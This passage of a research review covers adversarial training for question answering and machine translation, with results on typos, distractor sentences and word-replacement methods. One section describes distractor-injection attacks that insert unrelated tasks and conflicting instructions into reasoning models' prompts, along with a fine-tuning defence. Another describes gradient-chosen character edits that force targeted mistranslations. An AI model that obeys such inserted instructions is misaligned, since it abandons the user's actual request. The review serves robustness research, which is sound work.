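PQAT raised the smaller RoBERTa model's scores on all four datasets. F1 went from 91.54 to 92.33 on SQuAD 1.1 and from 83.18 to 84.79 on SQuAD 2.0, and accuracy on the examination questions went from 74.75% to 76.32%. The larger RoBERTa model also improved, but mostly by smaller amounts.

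Little of the improvement came from treating the passage and question separately, as PQAT does. On SQuAD 1.1, the exact-match score was 84.72 without adversarial training, 85.64 with standard adversarial training and 85.87 with PQAT. The standard method produced at least about three quarters of PQAT's gain on SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0 and the examination questions. The remaining difference is not much larger than the variation between runs.

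Distractor training probably lowers the clean score because it penalizes a cue that normally works. In ordinary SQuAD passages, as Wang and Bansal note, the sentence that most resembles the question usually contains the answer. A model that learns to rely less on this resemblance will miss some of those answers. By contrast, shifting word vectors by a few per cent doesn't move any sentences or much change how similar they are to the question. Training the model to give the same answer despite these small shifts discourages it from fitting quirks of the training examples. The program also recomputes the shifts as the model changes, so the model can't exploit a fixed pattern in them, such as a last sentence that is always wrong.

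The protection is correspondingly modest. On AddSent, F1 rose from 59.7 to 63.2 with the standard method and to 64.7 with PQAT, whereas distractor training had raised the score of Wang and Bansal's model by more than 34 points. But Yang and colleagues' models had never seen a distractor, so they gained up to five points against an attack outside their training data. Their clean score also rose.

### Questions that people wrote to fool a model

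People trying to trick a model don't follow a template, so their questions should contain fewer patterns for the model to exploit. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked people to write questions that a model would answer incorrectly. They collected a total of 36,000 questions using three increasingly strong models: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa.

Questions written to fool a weaker model also helped train a stronger one. After training on questions written to fool BiDAF, RoBERTa reached an F1 of 39.9 on questions it could not answer when trained on SQuAD. Training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself gave only a slightly higher score, 41.0. Models trained on these adversarial questions also did well on ordinary datasets, but less well when the questions had been written to fool stronger models.

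Comparing such a dataset with SQuAD doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial collection, because different people wrote the two sets at different times under different instructions. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning workers to write either questions that fooled a model or ordinary questions without a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets than models trained on the ordinary questions, but they did worse on a varied collection of datasets from other domains.

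This is a more serious problem than losing a point or two on SQuAD. Researchers usually hope that adversarial data will teach a model to rely less on superficial patterns, which should help it on unfamiliar text. One possible reason for the result is that people trying to fool a model concentrate on its weaknesses, so their questions cover ordinary cases less well. Maharana and Bansal found gains on other domains, but they kept all the original examples in the training data and added altered copies.

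### Second answers and inserted tasks

Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, suspected that models learn a shortcut because every training question has at most one answer. They gave about 20% of the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 a second, synthetic answer. The standard loss treats "no answer" as an answer located at a special marker at the start of the text, so they also changed the loss to train the model to give every candidate answer a low score when the question has no answer.

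They tested three pretrained models on two attacks. AddOneSent adds a single distractor, and the "negation" attack uses a distractor that repeats most of the question with "not" inserted. The table shows average F1 on answerable questions.

| Training | Ordinary passages | AddOneSent | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3 | 55.4 | 29.7 |
| New loss only | 80.7 | 52.5 | 26.3 |
| New loss and second answers | 78.4 | 68.5 | 62.0 |

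All of the added protection comes from the second answers. Tran and Kretchmar emphasize that the average drop under attack shrank from 40.7 points to 13.2, but nearly five points of that 27.5-point reduction come from the lower starting score. On unanswerable questions, F1 rose from 76.1 to 81.1, so the overall score on SQuAD 2.0 stayed level.

Newer language models face a cruder distraction, in which the inserted text gives them another task. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) inserted unrelated tasks, such as competition maths problems, into prompts, with instructions that conflicted with the original request. On a multiple-choice test, the instruction might be to choose option E whatever the question. These tests measure general ability rather than comprehension of a passage, but the defence is similar.

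The researchers fine-tuned four open reasoning models in two stages. The models first learned to imitate about 5,100 good responses to prompts with inserted tasks. They then trained on 1,500 pairs of responses, learning to prefer the one that ignored the inserted task. The table shows accuracy in percent for one model, Qwen3-8B, before and after both stages.

| Test | Ordinary prompts | With an inserted task |
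|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 84.0 → 82.1 | 4.5 → 57.8 |
| Mathematics | 94.4 → 93.2 | 28.3 → 76.0 |
| Following instructions | 85.0 → 85.6 | 37.1 → 46.8 |
| Using software tools | 55.6 → 53.4 | 31.5 → 51.1 |
| Judging other models' responses | 71.2 → 69.2 | 5.8 → 57.3 |

Almost all the improvement came from imitating good responses. Training on the pairs alone left accuracy on the knowledge test at 4.9%. The benefit also depended on the model. DeepSeek-Llama-8B gained about nine points on the knowledge test, but its accuracy at judging responses under attack fell from 5.2% to 3.2%.

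The test questions were new to the models, but the inserted tasks were of the same types as in training. Protection may not extend to other types. Training on injected sentences, for example, did not protect Tamber and colleagues' rerankers against small edits. Zhang and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models only with the task in the middle of the prompt. Before training, inserting the task at the end had lowered accuracy the most, by 60.4% on average, compared with 52.5% in the middle.

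## Does adversarial training protect translation against typos and small edits?

Adversarial training protects a translation model well against the kinds of typo it trained on, but often much less against other kinds. To measure this, researchers have to decide what counts as an error, because an edit that changes the meaning of the source sentence should also change the translation. A test that only looked for changed translations would wrongly count replacing "he's very adversarial" with "he's very friendly" as a successful attack.

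### Weighing the damage on both sides

Michel, Li and colleagues, in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, turned the requirement to preserve the source's meaning and destroy the output's into a formula. Let s be the similarity between the original and altered source sentences, from 0 to 1. Let q be the score of the model's usual translation against a human one, and q′ the score after the edit. The relative loss in quality is

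d = (q − q′) / q,

or 0 if the translation did not get worse. The attack succeeds if s + d > 1. This is the same as d > 1 − s, so the translation must lose a larger share of its quality than the source loses of its meaning.

Suppose the usual translation scores 0.60, and each of two edits lowers the score to 0.36, a relative loss of 0.40. The first edit misspells a word, and the edited source has a similarity of 0.85 to the original. Similarity and loss add up to 1.25, so the attack counts. The second edit replaces the main verb, which lowers the similarity to 0.50. The sum is then 0.90, so the attack doesn't count, although the translation got worse by the same amount.

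The formula works with any measure of similarity. Michel and colleagues had people rate 2,100 pairs of French or English sentences for similarity of meaning and compared the ratings with three automatic scores. chrF, which counts matching runs of characters, matched the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.59 in French and 0.50 in English. BLEU's correlations were 0.42 and 0.36.

These correlations are modest, and chrF can misjudge single sentences. In one example, two typos turned "C'était en Juillet 1969" into "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969". A French reader would still understand it, but the similarity score was only 0.54. The translation changed from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969.", dropping the month, yet the program recorded no loss. The formula therefore rejected what looks like a genuine adversarial example. The formula is more useful for comparing averages over many sentences.

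The researchers used it to compare three attacks on models that translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. Each attack changed three words per sentence and used gradients to choose them, as HotFlip does. The first could substitute any word, so "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") became "construisant faire cela ?", which replaces "why" with "building". The second could substitute only the ten words with the most similar vectors. The third swapped letters inside a word, as in "Puorquoi", as long as the result was not in the model's vocabulary. The table shows averages, multiplied by 100, for a recurrent network translating from French.

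| Permitted edits | Source similarity | Relative loss in translation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 74.3 | 25.6 | 99.9 |
| Words with similar vectors | 77.6 | 15.2 | 92.8 |
| Letter swaps | 86.6 | 23.6 | 110.2 |

Letter swaps were the only edits whose average sum exceeded 100 for every language and model. Using chrF probably raised their sums, since a swap leaves most characters in place.

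Michel and colleagues then trained this network on altered sentences paired with the original translations. This took less than twice as long as ordinary training. When the network trained only on sentences with letter swaps, the relative loss under that attack fell from 23.6 to 15.7, and BLEU on ordinary text stayed at about 35.3. When it trained only on sentences from the unrestricted attack, the relative loss from letter swaps rose to 25.7, and BLEU on ordinary text fell to 34.0. This is probably because the unrestricted attack can change a sentence's meaning and make the paired translation wrong, as when "Why do this?" is paired with a sentence that says "building". Giving the unaltered sentences half the weight in training restored BLEU to 35.3 but left the network just as vulnerable to letter swaps as before.

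Even the successful version can't have learned much about spelling. This network treats every word outside its vocabulary as the same unknown word, so it cannot detect that "Puorquoi" resembles "Pourquoi". It probably learned to translate sentences with a word missing.

### Scrambled letters and real misspellings

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested models that read characters or pieces of words, again on TED talks. They altered the source text in several ways, including these four:

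- swapping two neighbouring letters inside each word of at least four letters
- scrambling all the letters of every word
- replacing one letter in every word with a neighbour on the keyboard
- replacing words with misspellings that people had really made, taken from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing

They also trained new models only on altered text. The table shows BLEU scores for a network that reads French words letter by letter.

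| Trained on | Ordinary text | Swapped letters | Scrambled words | Keyboard typos | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swapped letters | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Scrambled words | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Real misspellings | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Mixture of the last three | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

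The first row shows how much errors hurt the ordinary model, but not which kind does the most harm, because the lists of real misspellings covered only about 41% of the French words, while scrambling and keyboard typos affected nearly all of them.

Training on one kind of error rarely helped with another, but training on scrambled words also protected against swapped letters, since a swap is a mild form of scrambling. Training on swapped letters did not protect against scrambling. The model trained on scrambled words did even worse on keyboard typos than the ordinary model. When Belinkov and Bisk examined its weights, they found that it gave nearly equal weight to every letter position, so it had largely learned to ignore letter order. It would then have to recognise a word by the letters it contains, and a keyboard typo changes one of them.

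They also built a model that ignores letter order because it represents each word by the average of its letters' vectors. It scored 34.3 on French whether or not the words were scrambled, but only 4.3 with keyboard typos. It also can't distinguish "form" from "from".

None of the artificial errors prepared the model for real misspellings. In a sample of about 40 real German misspellings, a third reflected pronunciation, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third left out letters. The artificial errors included neither kind. Training on real misspellings worked much better, but the training and test errors came from the same lists, which had fewer than three misspellings per word on average, so the model may have partly memorised them.

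A spelling checker was not enough either. Real misspellings lowered Google Translate's BLEU on French from 43.3 to 16.7, and accepting the first suggestion of Google's spelling checker raised it only to 21.4. On Czech, the checker made the result slightly worse.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) had more success with a different mixture of artificial errors, which included inserted letters. Training on this mixture recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU lost to real misspellings and changed BLEU on ordinary text by less than one point.

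However, the same training had no significant effect on translations of Reddit posts. One reason may be that the posts contain few misspellings. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) cite an estimate that about 2% of the English words in the posts are misspelled. The "natural" errors in the other tests are only partly natural, because a program inserts them into otherwise correct sentences. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) call them hybrid for this reason in their survey, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*.

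### Edits chosen to cause a particular mistake

A deliberate attacker can do more harm than accidental typos. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) applied HotFlip's method to translation, attacking the same kind of letter-reading network by replacing, inserting, deleting or swapping characters. They excluded edits that produced another known word, because changing the German "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), for example, should change the translation.

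If the attacker may edit every word, choosing the edits by gradient does little more damage than choosing them at random. On French, edits chosen by gradient lowered BLEU to between 4.3 and 5.0, depending on the type of edit, and random edits lowered it to between 4.9 and 7.0.

The gradient is far more useful for causing a particular mistake. Some mistakes are much worse than others. The paper recounts a case in which Facebook's system mistook an Arabic word for another that differs by one character and translated "good morning" as "attack them", causing a wrongful arrest. That error was an accident, but an attacker could try to cause one like it.

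One of the attacks removes a chosen word from the translation by raising the loss for that word alone. Changing "Auguste" to "Afuiguste" in a German sentence changed the woman's name in the English translation from "Augustine" to "Rutgers" and left the rest of the translation the same. For French, successful attacks changed 1.9 characters on average when they used the gradient and 7.7 when the edits were random.

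Ebrahimi and colleagues check whether the rest of the translation stays intact by comparing the attack's output with that of an ideal attack, which would change only the chosen word. They compute the BLEU score of each output against the original translation, then divide the actual attack's score by the ideal attack's. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the ratio is 0.75. The attack counts as successful if the ratio exceeds a set minimum.

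A second attack replaces the chosen word with a particular other word. In one example, changing "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut" turned "therapist" into "psychopath" in the translation. This kind of attack is much harder. Attacks that aimed for the model's hundredth most likely word succeeded less than a tenth as often as attacks that aimed for its second most likely.

Success is measured only by the translation, so attacks that make the source unreadable can count. To change "competition" to "throwaway" in the translation, the program changed "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". No reader could recover the original word from that, so failing to translate it is hardly a fault in the model.

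### Training against the stronger attack

Ebrahimi and colleagues next trained models on sentences in which the program had edited every word. They matched the proportions of the four types of edit to those in real misspellings. Training took about three times as long as usual. The table shows BLEU scores for French.

| Trained on | Ordinary text | Real misspellings | Keyboard typos | Scrambled words | Random edits | Gradient-chosen edits |
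|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 |
| Gradient-chosen edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 |
| Belinkov and Bisk's mixture | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 | 7.08 |
| Gradient-chosen edits, real misspellings and scrambled words | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 |

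Training on gradient-chosen edits protected the model against random edits as well as training on random edits did, and protected it better against keyboard typos and real misspellings. Training on random edits gave only limited protection against gradient-chosen ones. The training mixture that did best in Belinkov and Bisk's tests gave almost no protection against them, so a model that handles many kinds of typo can still be easy to attack.

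The gradient-trained model also lost little BLEU on ordinary text. Its score was 0.4 points lower in French, unchanged in German and 0.9 points lower in Czech, while training on random edits lowered the score by 3 to 4 points in each language. The choice of edits may not fully explain the difference. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept the unaltered sentences in the gradient-based training because BLEU on ordinary text suffered without them, but they modelled the random-edit training on Belinkov and Bisk's method, which had replaced those sentences.

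### What happens to an error inside the model

A translation model typically has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the translation. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) traced grammatical errors through the encoders of four pretrained systems. They introduced one error per sentence by changing an article, changing a preposition, or switching a noun between singular and plural.

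A single error lowers quality only slightly. When the multilingual model NLLB translated from English into Spanish, a wrong article lowered the COMET score from 78.34 to 77.60. Further training on sentences with wrong articles almost removed the gap. The model then scored 78.81 on correct sentences and 78.80 on incorrect ones. Further training on correct sentences alone left a gap of 0.68, so the improvement came from the errors in the training data. One attack searches for the word endings that lower BLEU most. Training on such examples reduced the gap the attack caused from 3.40 to 0.19.

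To see how the encoder handles errors, researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's vectors to tell whether a word was grammatically correct. The classifier's performance generally improved over the first half of the layers, then levelled off in the second half, or got worse if the model had trained on errors.

Issam and colleagues also measured how far the vectors of incorrect words were from those of the correct ones. The distance generally shrank from layer to layer, and in the models trained on errors it fell almost to zero. They conclude that the encoder first detects the error and then corrects it by moving the word's vector towards that of the correct word.

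Attention appears to help correct the errors. The researchers switched off one attention head at a time to find those that move the wrong word towards the right one. These heads draw on words a person would also check. When a French noun has the wrong number, they attend mainly to articles and adjectives, which also show number. Training on errors made the models rely more on such heads, especially in the later layers. Training only the encoder worked almost as well as training the whole model, while training only the decoder did not.

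The evidence for correction is stronger than the evidence for detection. The classifier shows that a layer contains information about the error, but not that the model uses it. The researchers point out that part of the decrease in distance is expected, because the encoder gradually mixes the same context into both words' vectors. Shared context does not as easily explain why the distance is much smaller after training on errors.

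Edits such as changing "proposal" to "proposals", or "under" to "over", can produce a correct sentence with a different meaning, which is the problem Michel and colleagues tried to solve. This may be one reason the classifier was poor at finding number errors in English, with an F1 of at most 0.48, compared with 0.84 in French. A model trained to give the original translation for such a sentence learns to ignore a real difference, so part of the improvement could be overstability.

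### Large language models and misspelt text

Large models resist typos much better than the systems of 2017 and 2018. Peters and Martins introduced typos into 10% to 100% of the words in a sentence and estimated how many COMET points a model would lose if every word contained a typo. The table shows the results for English into French. OPUS is a conventional model trained on one language pair, and Tower is a language model adapted for translation.

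| Model | Parameters | COMET, ordinary text | Loss from swapped letters | Loss from doubled letters | Loss from keyboard typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 0.23 billion | 87.7 | 71.0 | 47.4 | 73.4 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.1 | 21.8 | 3.6 | 25.1 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.8 | 18.7 | 2.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | not published | 88.8 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 8.2 |

The four models are almost equally good on ordinary text, but if a fifth of the words had swapped letters, OPUS would lose about 14 points and GPT-3.5 about one. The larger models also lost less quality on real social media posts. Peters and Martins compared translations of posts, mostly from Twitter, with translations of the same posts after people had corrected them. From English into German, estimated quality was lower for the uncorrected posts by 6.5 points with OPUS and 1.2 with GPT-3.5.

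GPT-3.5 is now an old model. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reports that in earlier tests on misspelt text, GPT-4 was the most robust model and came close to human performance.

Small open models remain more vulnerable, and how vulnerable they are depends on the language. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 models with about 1 to 13 billion parameters in 12 languages. Their program imitates human typing errors. For example, it replaces letters with their neighbours on each language's keyboard, and it swaps two letters only if different hands would type them.

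Typos harmed translation into English, where the typos are in the other language, more than translation from English. Across all tasks, which also included mathematics and reading comprehension, typos in 10% of the words lowered the Gemma models' average score by 1.5% in German, 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian, while the English score rose slightly.

### Where the robustness comes from

Training aimed at robustness explains little of this improvement. Peters and Martins report that none of the open models they tested used techniques designed for it. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, doesn't seem to help either. Zhao and colleagues found that it raised scores on clean text but left models about as sensitive to typos as before.

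Size helps models handle typos, but it isn't enough to make them robust. Typos in 10% of the words lowered the smallest Gemma model's average score by 9.9% and the largest one's by 3.7%, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Peters and Martins found a clearer counterexample in two multilingual translation models of nearly the same size. NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters handled swapped letters about as well as the 3.3-billion version, while M2M-100, with 1.2 billion, did nearly as badly as OPUS.

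That leaves noisy training data as a plausible cause. Web text contains many typos alongside correct spellings, so a language model may learn to read them incidentally. Zhao and colleagues suggest this because their models performed better with realistic typos than with random ones. When 70% of the words had typos, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 29.7 on translation with realistic typos and 24.2 with random ones.

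The evidence is indirect, though. Realistic typos may be easier to read, and the same model scored only 22.5 with errors taken from Wikipedia edits, although some of those edits replace a word with one that has a different meaning. A direct test would train two models of the same size on the same text, with the misspellings corrected for one of them, but none of these studies did that.

Small translation models still benefit greatly from measures to protect them against typos. Besides using adversarial training, developers can run the text through a spelling corrector before translating it. In Peters and Martins' English-to-French tests, a neural corrector raised the score of OPUS, a small model, by more than 40 COMET points when at least half of the words had typos, but it slightly lowered GPT-3.5's score.

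## Does adversarial training improve the translation of ordinary text?

Adversarial training usually raises a translation model's BLEU score on ordinary text, with published gains ranging from a fraction of a point to almost five points. However, random changes to the training sentences often help about as much and cost less, and the researchers behind the main studies didn't ask people whether the translations were better. (Wu, Xia and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Neural Machine Translation*, use "adversarial" for a different method, in which a translation model learns to fool a second network that tries to tell its output from human translations.)

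### Replacing words in both languages

Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, trained a Transformer, the network design that BERT also uses, on sentences with words replaced in both languages. In the source sentence, their program works as follows:

1. Pick a quarter of the words at random.
2. For each one, have a language model list the ten words most likely to fit the context.
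3. Compute the gradient of the translation loss for the original word's vector, and choose the candidate that moves the vector most nearly in the gradient's direction.

HotFlip would choose the candidate with the largest estimated increase in the loss, which favours large changes to the vector. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4), candidate A moves the vector by (0.3, 0.4), and candidate B moves it by (2, 0). HotFlip's estimates are 2.5 for A and 6 for B, so it would choose B. Cheng and colleagues compare only directions, so they would choose A, whose cosine similarity with the gradient is 1, compared with 0.6 for B.

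The target side needs a different kind of change. A decoder predicts each word of a translation from the source sentence and the words before it. During training, those earlier words come from a human translation and are always right, but in use they come from the model, so one mistake can lead to others. Cheng and colleagues therefore replace up to half of the words in the decoder's input but still train the decoder to produce the original translation. They mostly replace words that the model's attention weights link strongly to the altered source words.

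The total loss has four terms:

L = L_clean + L_robust + L_source + L_target.

L_clean is the ordinary translation loss. L_robust is −log P(y | x′, z′), where x′ is the altered source, z′ is the altered decoder input and y is the original translation. The last two terms train the language models that suggest replacements. These language models share their word vectors with the translation model.

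In Chinese-to-English translation, BLEU rose by 2.8 points on the best of five test sets and by 2.2 on average. In English-to-German translation, it rose from 28.40 to 30.01 for a large Transformer and from 27.30 to 28.34 for a smaller one.

The ablation shows where the Chinese gain came from. These scores are from the data that the researchers also used to choose their settings.

| Training | BLEU |
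|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.59 |
| With the language-model losses | 45.08 |
| With those losses and altered source words | 45.23 |
| With those losses and altered decoder input | 46.26 |
| With both alterations but no language-model losses | 46.61 |
| With everything | 46.95 |

Altering only the source words, the usual form of adversarial training, added 0.15 BLEU points, while altering only the decoder's input added 1.18. When the researchers replaced half of the source words and left the decoder's input alone, BLEU fell to 44.25, below the score for ordinary training. Some of the replacements probably made the paired translation wrong.

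### Comparing simpler methods

Cheng and colleagues also trained the same kind of network with several simpler methods. One of them, back-translation, creates extra training pairs by having another model translate target-language sentences into the source language. The table shows average BLEU over the five Chinese-to-English tests.

| Training | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.7 |
| Shifted source word vectors | 43.6 |
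| Random source words blanked out (word dropout) | 43.6 |
| Random words replaced in both languages | 43.9 |
| 1.2 million back-translated sentences | 44.9 |
| Adversarial replacements in both languages | 45.0 |
| Adversarial replacements and back-translation | 46.5 |

Random replacement improved translation about half as much as adversarial replacement did, and back-translation improved it nearly as much. Combining adversarial replacement with back-translation gained 3.8 points, a little less than the sum of their separate gains. The two methods probably help in partly different ways, so adversarial replacement is not just a substitute for more data.

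### Blending adversarial sentences

A year later, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *AdvAug*, created two adversarial versions of each sentence pair and blended them. If a word's replacements have the vectors e′ and e″, the model trains on

λe′ + (1 − λ)e″,

where λ is a random number, usually fairly close to one half. The model learns to give the same output probabilities for the blend as it gives for the original sentence, much as in virtual adversarial training. A second part of the method blends unrelated sentence pairs from the ordinary training data.

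Adversarial training raised BLEU over ordinary training by up to 4.9 points on Chinese to English (3.8 on average), up to 3.3 on English to French, and 2.3 on English to German. It also took about 3.3 times as long.

The 2020 paper also includes a control that blends only ordinary sentences. It averaged 44.9 on the five Chinese tests, almost the same as the 2019 method's 45.0, and scored slightly higher on English to German, with 28.58 compared with 28.34. Blending adversarial sentences raised the Chinese average to 46.7 without the second part of the method and 47.1 with it. Training on two adversarial versions without blending them brought no gain over the 2019 method.

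A more informative control would blend two randomly altered versions of each sentence. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on using gradients to choose the replacements.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. The ordinary Transformer averaged 43.3 on the Chinese tests in the 2020 paper, half a point more than in the 2019 paper. Against the newer baseline, the 2019 method's gain falls from 2.2 to 1.7 points, and the gain from random replacement falls from 1.1 to 0.6.

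### Shifting the word vectors

In *Effective Adversarial Regularization for Neural Machine Translation*, Sato, Suzuki and Kiyono (2019) applied the embedding-space methods of Miyato and colleagues to translation. They used about 200,000 sentence pairs from TED talks and averaged each result over five training runs. Shifting vectors in both the encoder and the decoder worked best, and virtual adversarial training did better than ordinary adversarial training.

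Virtual adversarial training raised a Transformer's BLEU by an average of 0.9 points across French and German, in both directions. After the researchers added back-translated data, it raised BLEU by 1.2 points. This suggests that the method does more than make up for a shortage of data, since the extra sentences should otherwise have reduced its benefit.

But the gain is much smaller on a large collection of human translations. The *AdvAug* paper reports that Sato and colleagues' method added only 0.16 BLEU to English-to-German translation with 4.5 million sentence pairs.

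### Random changes at the same cost

In *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, Takase and Kiyono (2021) asked whether the adversarial shifts are worth the computing time. They compared the shifts with replacing about 10% of words at random and with word dropout, which here sets about 10% of the word vectors to zero. The table shows BLEU scores for German to English in the first row and for English to German, with larger networks, in the others.

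| Training data | Ordinary | Random replacement | Word dropout | Adversarial shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 pairs | 35.22 | 35.53 | 35.64 | 36.09 |
| 4.5 million pairs | 26.88 | 27.57 | 27.52 | 27.34 |
| The same plus 20 million back-translated | 29.02 | 29.73 | 29.78 | 29.43 |

The adversarial shifts did best only on the small dataset, and they made training two to three times slower. To make the computing time roughly equal, Takase and Kiyono gave the random methods twice as many training steps on the small dataset, and a combination of replacement and dropout then reached 36.2.

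The shifts didn't make the model much more robust to altered text either. With 10% of the source words replaced at random, BLEU was 17.80 for the ordinary model, 18.08 for the adversarially trained one, and 23.13 for one trained on random replacements weighted towards similar words. But a model can score higher on this test by ignoring the replacement words, which a faithful translation would include.

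Takase and Kiyono found that shifting vectors adversarially has little advantage over random noise. They did not test the two methods with larger reported gains, doubly adversarial inputs and AdvAug, so their results do not show whether the same is true of choosing words adversarially.

### Regularisation, data or context?

The best-supported explanation is regularisation, which means discouraging a model from fitting quirks of its training examples. In the *AdvAug* experiments, the ordinary model's BLEU on held-out Chinese sentences peaked after about 20,000 training steps and then declined. With the blended sentences, BLEU did not decline significantly even after 100,000 steps. Noise also helped larger networks more, which is consistent with regularisation if larger networks overfit more easily. In Takase and Kiyono's study, the best methods added about 0.1 points to a smaller Transformer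 and 0.7 to a larger one when training on 4.5 million pairs.

Another possibility is that the model learns to make better use of context. If half of the decoder's previous words may be wrong, the model has to rely more on the source sentence. In an example that fits this explanation, Cheng and colleagues replaced a Chinese word for "close" with a synonym. The ordinary model's translation then left out "China and Russia", while the adversarially trained model kept it.

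But altering the decoder's input did not generally help. When Takase and Kiyono randomly replaced words in the larger network, BLEU rose by 0.01 points if they changed only the decoder's input, by 0.39 if they changed only the source, and by 0.69 if they changed both. Scheduled sampling, which gives the decoder some of the model's own predictions during training, added only 0.11. Sato and colleagues also got better results from shifting the encoder's vectors than the decoder's. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because they replaced far more words and chose them by gradient. None of these researchers measured how much their models relied on the source sentence, so the explanation based on that reliance remains untested.

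### Would readers notice the difference?

All of these studies measured translation quality with BLEU. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared BLEU differences with human judgements for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. It estimates that BLEU gives the higher score to the system people prefer about 65% of the time when the scores differ by 1.06 points, and 80% when they differ by 2.34. Agreement never reaches 90%, however large the difference.

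These averages combine two very different situations. A two-point difference matched human preference about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. This helps explain why *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that differences of one to two points correspond to a real improvement only about half the time. That analysis used systems from an annual competition, which come from many different teams.

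An adversarially trained model is a modified version of its baseline, so the more favourable figure applies, and the gains of two points or more are probably real. However, the Chinese tests compare each output with four human translations, which raises BLEU scores, so a one-point gain there may represent a smaller improvement than it does elsewhere.

Adversarial shifts and random replacement differ by only 0.2 to 0.6 points in the table above, and differences that small match human preferences only slightly more often than chance. We can fairly conclude that random changes work about as well as adversarial ones, but not that they work better.

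Rescoring the old translations with newer metrics might not settle such close comparisons. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that when metrics scored nine systems without using a human translation, the scores spanned only about 3% to 6% of the scale, so small fluctuations could change the ranking.

Human judgement would be better evidence. Sato and colleagues print three example translations, including one of a German question about who in the room has a mobile phone with them. The ordinary model's translation ends "has a cell phone in it ?", and the adversarially trained model's, which ends "has a cell phone with me ?", is no better.

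### Learning where a translator is weak

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, used adversarial examples to look for recurring weaknesses. They trained an attacking program by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It goes through the source sentence from left to right and either keeps each word or replaces it with one that has a similar vector. A second network checks whether the altered sentence still matches the human translation. The program receives a reward at each step as long as the altered sentence passes this check, and a larger one at the end if the translation's BLEU score has fallen.

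Once trained, the program needs neither the translation model's gradients nor a human translation, so it can produce adversarial examples quickly. In Chinese-to-English translation, its examples lowered a Transformer's BLEU score from 44.06 to 35.48. A gradient-based search lowered the score by about the same amount, and people rated both sets of altered sentences at about 3.8 out of 5 for how well they kept the original meaning.

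The program most often attacked names of people, places and organisations, numbers, and suffixes. In one sentence, changing only the suffix of the Chinese word for a perpetrator changed the translation from "the persons involved in the case" to "the victim". In another, the program wrote "fifth" and "seventh" with digits instead of Chinese characters and made a few other small changes. In the resulting translation, voters were electing "five presidents of France and seven presidents of the republic".

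Zou and colleagues point out that names and numbers are known to be hard to translate, while the problem with suffixes had received less attention. But some of the apparent weakness may come from the attack itself. Names often have vectors close to those of other names, so the attack can swap one name for another, which changes the correct translation. If the second network doesn't detect the change, the program is rewarded for an error the translator didn't make.

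The researchers then generated an adversarial example from each of the 1.3 million training sentences and trained the model further on both sets. BLEU on the test sentences built to fool the original model rose from 35.48 to 40.31, but the researchers don't report attacking the retrained model with new examples. On ordinary test sentences, BLEU fell from 44.06 to 43.60, and on TED talks, which the model had not trained on, it rose from 11.27 to 11.73. Zou and colleagues see the gain on TED talks as a sign of overall robustness, but the loss on ordinary text was the same size, 0.46 points. They also don't report results for a model trained equally long on unaltered sentences.

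When they reversed the final reward to look for edits that improve a translation, they found no overall gain, but tiny edits did improve many individual translations. For example, replacing a full stop with a dash made the model include the name "Qian Qichen", which it had left out before.

### Translation by large language models

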